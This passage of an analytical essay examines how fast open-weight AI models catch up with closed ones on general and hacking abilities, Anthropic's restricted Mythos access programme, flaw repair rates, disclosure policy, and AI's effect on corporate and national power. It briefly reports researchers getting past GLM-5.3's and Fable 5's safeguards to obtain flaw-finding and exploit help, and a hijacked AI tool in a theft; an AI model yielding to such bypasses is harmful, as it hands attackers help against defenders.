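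Older measurements of f are closer to 3 than to 10. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so its training cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. They also report that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these two trends reduce training cost by a factor of √2 × 2^(12/9), or about 3.6, a year. At that rate, the cost takes 3.6 years to fall from $100 million to $1 million.

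Those figures end in 2022 and mostly concern image recognition. Epoch AI's data on language models allow a newer comparison. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and DeepSeek released an updated version of its R1 model three months later. The two have almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but by Epoch AI's estimates DeepSeek's model took about an eighth as much computation to train. This can't be the normal pace of progress, because an eightfold reduction every three months would be more than 4,000-fold a year. DeepSeek may have used its chips more efficiently, learned from other companies' models or tuned its model to the tests. Whatever the mix of causes, a capable developer just behind the leader can sometimes match it with much less computation than the long-run rate implies.

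### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. He took each major open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time, and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier, which puts open models about three months behind. (Jamie Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, had picked that very day for open models to reach the frontier.)

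The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. If a new open model comes out every four months and is two months behind on its first day, the lag climbs from two months to six before the next release and averages four. An estimate made on release day will therefore show a shorter lag than an average over the year.

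Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and measured the lag back to the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, it counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scoring. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

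Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) compares models on an index of cyber abilities alone. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Government testers have compared open and closed models directly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open models from 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models four to seven months older. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026)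 and GLM-5.2 comparable to older American models (CAISI, 2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates much shorter lags from general scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

| Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall ability | About 8 months |
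| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |

A single model's measured lag can more than triple depending on the test, partly because developers can tune a model to tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on the public ones, but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The longer lag is probably the better estimate for work that developers haven't tuned a model to do.

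The gap between models also seems wider on long tasks than on short ones. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of the simulated attack and then stalled. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks to test on.

A model can be close to the frontier overall and still lag far behind in one dangerous skill. By Raschka's method, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier when its weights came out in July 2026, and Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, called it a true frontier model. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. The leading closed models achieved the most serious result, making the target run the attacker's own code, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

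It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had found open models six to ten months behind on hacking through most of 2025, so its latest estimate is shorter. But Epoch AI's average lag for general ability rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026.

The spread of cyberattack abilities provides a direct check on these estimates. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. GLM-5.3 followed in August, according to *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it also had strong abilities of this kind. The gap of four or five months is shorter than Barry's estimate, probably because a similar ability is a looser standard than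 an equal score. Fasano and his colleagues could also get past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and therefore has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous.

### Unreleased models and running costs

Nearly all these estimates measure the lag from the closed model's public release. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and uses it internally until releasing it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in July. The measured lag is three months, but the ability has existed for six. The extra three months help defenders only if the developer tells them about the ability before release.

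The estimates are also little help in judging who can afford to run the models. Simon Willison, a software developer, reported that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes half a byte after compression, the weights alone fill 1.4 terabytes and need 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people own that much hardware. Smaller models catch up later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Someone who can't wait can rent a large open model from a hosting company, but the company may notice what they do with it.

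Renting can be cheap. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents on tasks that both models always solved.

Low prices let an attacker make up for a weaker model with more attempts. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one try out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. At a 10% success rate, ten independent tries give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10), about the same as one try with a leading model. Repeated tries work in AISI's simulation because nobody is defending the network, but on a real network the failed attacks might alert the owner.

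Longer runs help too. According to The Decoder, a news site, Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking task AI can complete has been doubling every 5.7 months. Open models were about 5.7 months behind, so they could handle tasks about half as long. But when the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens (pieces of text) instead of two million, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That equals about ten months of progress at the measured pace. If open models gain as much from longer runs, an attacker who uses five times as many tokens could more than make up for the lag.

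### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, could shorten the lag because the second developer doesn't have to discover everything for itself. In the earlier example, suppose distillation immediately cut the cost of matching the leader's model from $100 million to $10 million. With f at 3, the small developer would wait 2.1 years instead of 4.2. But distillation requires access to the stronger model, so the leader can delay copying by keeping the model to itself or by detecting and blocking customers who collect answers in bulk.

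Stealing a model's weights can remove the lag for the thief. Pilz and colleagues expect rival companies, states and perhaps large terrorist groups to try. A state that steals a model will probably keep it secret, so the measured lags won't reflect the theft, even though one dangerous user has the ability months early. If the thief publishes the weights, the ability becomes available to everyone.

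Secrecy about methods lengthens the lag before frontier abilities become widely available. OpenAI published details of how it built GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. When leaders stop publishing, better methods spread mainly through leaks, staff who change jobs and rivals who make the same discovery. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead by training on feedback from their users. The lag would then depend partly on adoption, since developers with more users would have more feedback to train on.

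Limits on computing power, including US controls on chip exports, could also delay the next open model. Their effect is uncertain because, according to Lambert, Moonshot built Kimi K3 with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI have.

The lag also depends on whether a few companies keep publishing their models' weights. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3-235B in 2025 but offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as an online service in 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that US officials considered banning open weights in summer 2026 but decided against it. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on the day Raschka measured Kimi K3.1 Pro at 93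 days behind. If Chinese companies had not published their weights, the public would have been nearly three months further behind.

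## Whether defenders or attackers put new abilities to use first

A lag of a few months before attackers get a new ability protects people only if defenders use the time. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave some defenders early access. By November, Anthropic's models had found almost 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had repaired 629 of them. Companies that controlled their own code made repairs much faster.

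### Who had Mythos and who did not

Anthropic withheld the model because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The examples in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) include a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in a widely used video program. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of the video program five million times without catching the flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor cite fuzzers, which are tools of this kind, as a technology that ended up favouring defenders.

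Project Glasswing, the access programme, began on 7 April with eleven partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. ProSight, a financial industry association, names Citigroup and Bank of America among the banks with access.

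Most of the world's governments and central banks had no access to Anthropic's Mythos. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that by early June the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had the model, and Anthropic had offered it to the European Union. OpenAI had released its own restricted hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, soon after Mythos and had decided to give the European Commission access.

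The gap was just as wide within banking. An opinion piece in American Banker pointed out that community banks, credit unions and payment processors were not partners, which made them targets. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* raises the same worry about microfinance lenders and mobile-money firms, many of which cannot afford equivalent defences. But Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank, said that although everyone was trying to get access, it was right to limit it for now, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

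Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that the project's first group did not represent power, water and health care well. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some from those industries. Fifth Third, a regional American bank, also received an invitation, according to Tearsheet's *What Fifth Third's invitation to Project Glasswing says about the bank's role*. Even so, Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the strongest tools, and two hundred partners are at most 0.1% of that number.

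Choosing partners by how many other people they protect was still sensible. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But these suppliers don't set a clinic's passwords or watch its network for intruders.

### The June ban

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards blocked a wide range of cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. Three days later the American government ordered Anthropic to stop giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States.

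The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff and gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was legally an export control, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how an attacker could use one of the flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model tested could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the order took a tool away from defenders while attackers could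 still get the same help from other models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the matter, although it says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, also thought the safeguards very strong.

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI said it would at first limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. The Commerce Department withdrew its controls on Anthropic on 30 June. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cites a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users.

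Some American defenders therefore lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and foreign partners lost it for longer. The direct damage was probably small, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models and partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview. Still, a foreign bank or ministry that builds its defences around an American model now knows that it can lose the model overnight and without explanation.

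In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who can apply for the level that suits their work. It moved the Glasswing partners into one of these tiers.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

In its *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Other companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

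Open-source projects were slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had repaired 75, or 14%. Anthropic said the number was low partly because the reports were recent and maintainers had made some repairs without announcing them. But several maintainers said they were badly overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

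A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows where the flaws had got to by 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers repaired | 629 |

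Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review and another 1,862 after outside firms had reviewed them. More than 4,000 confirmed flaws had not reached maintainers by that second route, though some were duplicates of bugs that other people had already reported. Maintainers had repaired 12% of everything Anthropic reported. That share was no better than in May, although the May figure covers only serious flaws.

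Flaws can't be repaired faster than the slowest stage of finding, checking and fixing them. Suppose models can find 200 flaws a day, reviewers can check 35 and maintainers can repair 4. Only 4 get repaired each day, and a better model that finds 400 only makes the queue longer. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) similarly describes human checking as the company's bottleneck. The new service scans projects whose maintainers sign up and sends them the findings directly.

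That moves some of the checking to the maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the example of curl, a program for transferring data. Its maintainers had published how they handled 34 reports from the service. They decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had nine still to assess. The outside firms' confirmation rate of 94% is much higher, partly because they count a bug as real even if the maintainer sees no need to fix it.

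VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, calls the programme's record a staggering failure. It counts only 217 repairs because it uses the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard total is nearly three times that. VulnCheck's harshest comparison probably exaggerates the gap for the same reason. It compares almost 12,000 new findings with 15 new repairs between 8 September and 2 November. New findings still outnumbered new repairs, because no plausible undercount of repairs would close a gap that large.

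### Two clocks

An attacker may use a flaw before the people at risk have installed a repair.

Attackers seem to be finding software flaws faster. By convention, someone who finds a flaw gives the software's maker 90 days before publishing it. Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that from January 2027 it would cut this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. The 90-day period was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic now sees other people rediscovering flaws more often, and it no longer believes that a flaw will stay private for months.

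Delay matters more when other people are likely to find the same flaw. For example, if the chance that someone else finds it were a hypothetical 2% a month, the chance that it stays private for three months would be 0.98³, or 94%. At 20% a month, that chance would fall to 0.8³, or 51%, though the chance that it stays private for one month would still be 80%. VulnCheck reports that the number of Anthropic's findings listed as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, and it thinks other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

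Rediscovery by an honest researcher does no harm, and attackers have used few of these flaws so far. VulnCheck knew of two that attackers had exploited, out of 442 catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic. This is mildly good news for early access, but the number would also be low if most of the flaws were of little use to criminals, who ignore the great majority of published flaws.

On the defenders' side, Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. That average appears to cover only the flaws they had already repaired, which were a small minority. The programme was also only about six weeks old, so the slowest repairs could not have been finished yet. The typical repair time for all the reported flaws must be longer than two weeks, unless most of them had been reported within the previous two weeks.

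A repair also has to reach the people who use the software, and the evidence on how quickly this happens in slower sectors is indirect. In *Target-rich, cyber-poor*, Ruger and Barbeschi cite an industry analysis of more than 2.25 million connected medical devices. It found that 96% of the health care organisations had devices with flaws that attackers were already known to exploit. Attackers had therefore begun exploiting these flaws before the organisations had fixed them on all their devices. Shortages of money and staff are part of the reason. In a World Economic Forum survey, 51% of non-governmental organisations said they lacked the resources for cybersecurity.

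Such delays caused harm before the current generation of AI. In 2017 a computer worm disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide. Microsoft had released a fix about two months earlier. Organisations that had installed it were safe from that route of attack, but those that had not were still exposed.

Shorter disclosure windows will help some defenders and hurt others. Besides the 30-day limit, Anthropic will publish full technical details 30 days after a fix comes out, instead of 45. A company that updates within a week loses nothing, but a clinic that takes six months will run the old version for about five months after the details appear, up from four and a half. Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software, but this depends on the supplier and doesn't help a clinic that is slow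 to install an ordinary update.

### What is visible of attackers' use of AI

Developers can watch what people do with their models. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a September 2026 report with case studies of attempts to use Claude for malicious purposes, which Anthropic's staff had identified and disrupted over the previous eight months. According to Chatham House, Google has reported that a criminal group used AI to find a software flaw. So criminals use AI for the skilled part of hacking as well as for writing messages.

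Reports like these can't show how common such use is. A developer sees only its own customers, not people who run open-weight models privately, and it publishes only the cases it caught. Security firms can often see an attack but not the tools behind it, because a break-in looks much the same whether a person or a model found the way in. The companies also stand to gain from alarming reports, because they sell either the models or protection against them.

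Some crime also gets past software defences without exploiting a software flaw. At one partner bank, a criminal took over a customer's email account, made fake phone calls and tried to transfer $1.5 million. Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop the payment. A small bank may well face the same fraud, but in May 2026 it would not have had access to Mythos.

The largest software makers put the new abilities to use before attackers did. They had Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. That gave Mozilla enough time to repair hundreds of flaws, but most of the volunteers needed longer, and many small organisations never had a comparable tool to try.

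### Outages, a theft and weak cryptography

Hurrying causes problems of its own. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorganChase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

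AI's discovery of flaws is indirectly connected to outages, because organisations are racing to repair the flaws it has found, and a hasty repair can break a working system. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this. That official explanation covers only one of the outages, and it would be a mistake to extend it to the others. Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Apple were all early Glasswing partners, but they are also among the world's largest technology users and would feature in almost any list of big outages.

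It is still plausible that a surge in patches would slow defenders down. Suppose one in 200 untested patches stops a system. An organisation that installs 10 untested patches a month then has about a 5% chance of an outage that month (1 − 0.995^10). With 50 patches, the chance is about 22%. According to Anthropic's May update, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. A hospital has good reason to test patches first, since an outage can harm patients much as an attack would, but each week of testing leaves the flaw open for another week.

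The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance involved a different danger, the hijacking of an AI tool. Hackers took about $6.3 billion in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record, November 2026). Futurism, reporting on Binance's own investigation, said the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked the tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, argues in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, November 2026) that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element in the theft; the other steps needed no AI.

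If Segal is right, the theft is poor evidence that attackers have pulled ahead in their use of AI, but better evidence against treating a high adoption rate as a sign of good defence. An AI tool with access to a company's systems gives anyone who takes control of it the same power it gives staff, and a firm that had adopted no AI would not have had this particular weakness. A survey of adoption could count the tool as progress even in a year when it helped thieves. One theft can't show whether AI tools cause more losses than they prevent.

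Slow adopters are more clearly at risk from the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reports that unreleased models from each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will now switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

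Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026). The Financial Times reported that the discovery did not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on. Because the details are secret, the public can't tell which systems are most exposed. The secrecy gives defenders some time, but two developers made such discoveries separately, which is a reason to expect that others will too. Nobody outside the companies and governments involved can judge how much time defenders have.

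Cryptography protects a connection only if both ends support the same method. If one side can use the new standard from date t₁ and the other from date t₂, the connection can be safe from:

max(t₁, t₂)

If a large bank switches to a new encryption standard in June 2027 but one of its suppliers runs old equipment until 2031, their connection stays on the old standard until 2031 unless the bank refuses to deal with the supplier. An attacker can also record encrypted data today and read it once a method of breaking the encryption is available, so a late switch does not protect what the supplier has already sent. On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch. A small firm usually cannot switch until its software and equipment suppliers do.

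### Which of these problems have a weakest link

The old-equipment problem fits a weakest-link account well, because both sides must wait for the slower one. An attack in India that FinDev Gateway describes also fits. In July 2024, criminals used ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, against a technology supplier to hundreds of small rural banks. The attack disrupted payments at nearly 300 institutions, and it made little difference how careful each bank had been with its own computers. Customers could not make digital transactions or withdraw cash.

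Hospitals with out-of-date devices are closer to what Grossklags and colleagues call the weakest target, because a break-in at one mainly harms that hospital and its patients. The 2017 worm was somewhere between the two. It spread between unpatched computers, so leaving one unpatched endangered others, but mostly those that were also unpatched.

Firefox is the clearest example of the best-shot rule, because Mozilla had a strong model and enough engineers, and a single repair could protect everyone who updated the browser. For open-source code, the rule applies to finding a flaw, but distributing the repair is slower. Anthropic can find a flaw for everyone, as it did in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices. The maintainers have since repaired it, but customers remain exposed until the makers of their devices pass the repair on.

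The Binance theft and the NSA outages suggest that the organisations in danger are not always those slowest to adopt AI. Binance was a rich company with its own AI tools, and the NSA outages apparently happened because the agency repaired its systems quickly.

### Defences that nobody can download

In *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), Leicht and Phillips-Robins, fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that Mythos was in some ways an easy case. They say a few weeks may have been enough for companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, which could repair their own software and send out the fixes. Biological defences take much longer, because scientists have to develop vaccines, factories have to make protective equipment, and governments have to set up systems to detect new diseases.

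Software defenses can spread faster than physical ones largely because software is easy to copy. The millionth copy of a software patch costs almost nothing, while the millionth respirator needs as much material as the first. If a country wants 300 million reusable respirators and its factories can make 5 million a month, production will take 60 months. Tripling the number of factories would cut that to 20 months, plus the time to build them.

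Defenses can take a long time to reach people even when they are developed exceptionally fast. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first regulator approved a fully tested vaccine about 11 months later. Most of the world's people had to wait much longer for a dose. AI may shorten the design stage further, but clinical trials, manufacturing and delivery will still take time.

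Holding back a model therefore helps defenders less in biology than it did with browsers. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that a government relying only on pre-release approval would have to delay models for as long as the defences took to build. They recommend that governments start on defences earlier, with measures much like Toner's, although they think perfect protection is nearly impossible.

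Open-weight models make an early start more important, since they have recently trailed the most advanced models by months. If the country in the example first ordered respirators on the day a dangerous model appeared, and an open-weight equivalent followed six months later, the country would have 30 million respirators by then, a tenth of what it needed.

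## Whether unequal adoption shifts power between companies and states

The organisations that got Mythos Preview in April 2026 had a head start on their competitors, and the company that built it had a longer one. A head start can make a company or country richer without giving it power over others. Power, in the sense that matters for catastrophic risk, is the ability to make people accept what they would otherwise refuse and to stop them from undoing it later. Money helps buy that ability, but many rich companies and countries have little of it.

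### Firms that adopt early

Firms that adopt AI early tend to be large and may be better managed, so they would probably do well even without AI. Studies that try to isolate the effect of adoption find fairly small or delayed gains. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), which surveys research on AI in organisations, lists a study of European and American firms between 2019 and 2024 in which adoption raised labour productivity by about 4%. The gain came from capital deepening, meaning more equipment and software per worker, and went mainly to large firms. In a study of American workplaces in 2017 and 2021, older workplaces that adopted AI did worse at first and gained later.

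A single productivity gain of 4% won't let a firm dominate its industry. But a firm that gained 4% on its rivals every year for ten years would end up 48% more productive than them, and that might be enough. These studies don't show whether gains compound this way, and their data end before AI agents could do long tasks.

Small firms sometimes gain too. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) uses instrumental variables, a method based on a factor that affects whether a firm adopts AI but should not otherwise affect its results. Among small firms, a 1% rise in the estimated chance of introducing an AI device was associated with a 0.85–0.98% rise in labour productivity. The result for large firms was not statistically significant, probably because there were few of them. If that 1% means a percentage point, a small firm that went from no chance to certainty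 would more than double its productivity, so I trust the direction of the result more than its size. The study is also about firms selling products that contain AI, which is different from using AI at work.

The evidence for the largest American companies is only correlational. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that deep adoption rose from 1% in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025. Technology companies accounted for two thirds of the 2025 figure. Adoption had no significant link to revenue per employee, but among technology companies, adopters had a higher market value relative to the cost of replacing their assets. Investors may expect adopters to gain a lead that has not yet shown up in revenue.

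A lead in market share can also vanish as rivals adopt. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical model, each firm's share of customers' spending equals its share of total output:

Revenue of firm i = D × Yᵢ ÷ (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N)

D is total spending, Yᵢ is the output of firm i, and N is the number of firms. Suppose ten firms each make 10 units and customers spend $100 million, so each firm takes in $10 million. If one firm automates and doubles its output, it makes 20 of the 110 units and takes in about $18 million. Once the other nine do the same, each firm makes 20 of 200 units and takes in $10 million again. A firm that refused to automate while the other nine did would take in only about $5 million, so all ten had a reason to automate. In the full model, they can end up worse off than before because the workers they lay off spend less.

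Firms also learn from one another. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) estimates that doubling a firm's own AI staff is associated with about 1% more sales, and doubling the AI expertise at other firms with flat hierarchies with about 0.5% more. Both effects are small, but the second suggests that a pioneer's competitors get part of the benefit.

On this evidence, a bank or retailer is unlikely to gain much power by adopting AI a year or two early. It may gain customers, but its rivals can buy the same models from the same few suppliers.

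### Developers and their chips

The suppliers can use models that nobody else can buy. By August, Anthropic had an unreleased model stronger than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic and OpenAI also used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December.

Little is known about how long these private leads last. In one case with public dates, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Claude Fable 5 to the public nine weeks later. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before the announcement, so their lead lasted at least nine weeks. The lead lasted longer in cybersecurity because Fable 5's safeguards blocked many requests.

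The cryptographic discovery is the clearest example so far of a private ability that could give a developer power. A developer that found a more serious weakness and told nobody might be able to read other people's secrets. Two developers made such discoveries separately, which is somewhat reassuring because it means neither can have been far ahead of the other in this skill.

Computing power is harder to copy than a model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and that China had about 15%. The estimate is rough at best, because it covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips and is now more than a year old. Open weights do little to narrow this gap. If two companies download the same model, the one with a million chips can run 100 times as many copies as the one with 10,000, and do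 100 times as much research or hacking at once.

Governments may not own the chips they would need. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has asked for $4.2 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", which Congress had not approved by August. But developers need land and electricity for the buildings that house their chips, and a government can interfere with both.

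### Ding's theory of great powers

Inventing a general-purpose technology first may matter less to a country than using it widely. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable.

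Ding disputes an older theory that a country rises by dominating the most important new industries. Ding thinks these "leading sectors" are too small a part of the economy. As an invented example, suppose one industry makes up 3% of a country's output and doubles its productivity. Total output rises by about 3%. If a general technology raises productivity by only 10%, but across 80% of the economy, output rises by about 8%. Growth from a general technology takes decades and needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to each industry. Ding calls the schools, courses and associations that train them "skill infrastructure".

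His main historical contrast is between Germany and the United States before the First World War. Germany had the leading scientists and the breakthroughs in chemistry, but American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries and applied basic chemical processes more widely than German firms did. The United States, not Germany, overtook Britain as the leading economy. Japan's case was similar. Its companies led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

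In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory explains the past better than it guides policy, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want to know which institutions work, and worry that Ding identifies good ones by looking at which countries succeeded.

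David Kang argues that Japan was too small. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it can match American output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size. At its peak in the early 1990s, Japan had 71% of American GDP and about 85% of American GDP per head. China now has about 65% of American GDP and lags much further behind in efficiency.

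Ding's two figures for Japan can't both use the same prices. Japan had about half the American population, so 85% per head would give it only about 42% of American GDP. His point still holds after this correction. If power is measured as GDP times GDP per head, with the United States at 1, Japan scored at least about 0.36 (0.42 × 0.85), while China scores about 0.10 (0.65 × 0.16). But this is only one way to measure power, and it gives a lot of weight to wealth per person. For military power, the number of drones a country's factories can make may matter more.

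Ding expected the United States to spread AI better than China because it has more software engineers throughout its economy. The data for 2026 fit this only loosely. Microsoft estimated that the United States ranked 21st in the world in the share of people using generative AI, although leaders such as Singapore are too small to become great powers through wide use of AI. There is no comparably good figure for China, because American companies see little of what people use there. Steckler holds nearly the opposite view, that China has invested in the means of spreading AI that the United States struggles with.

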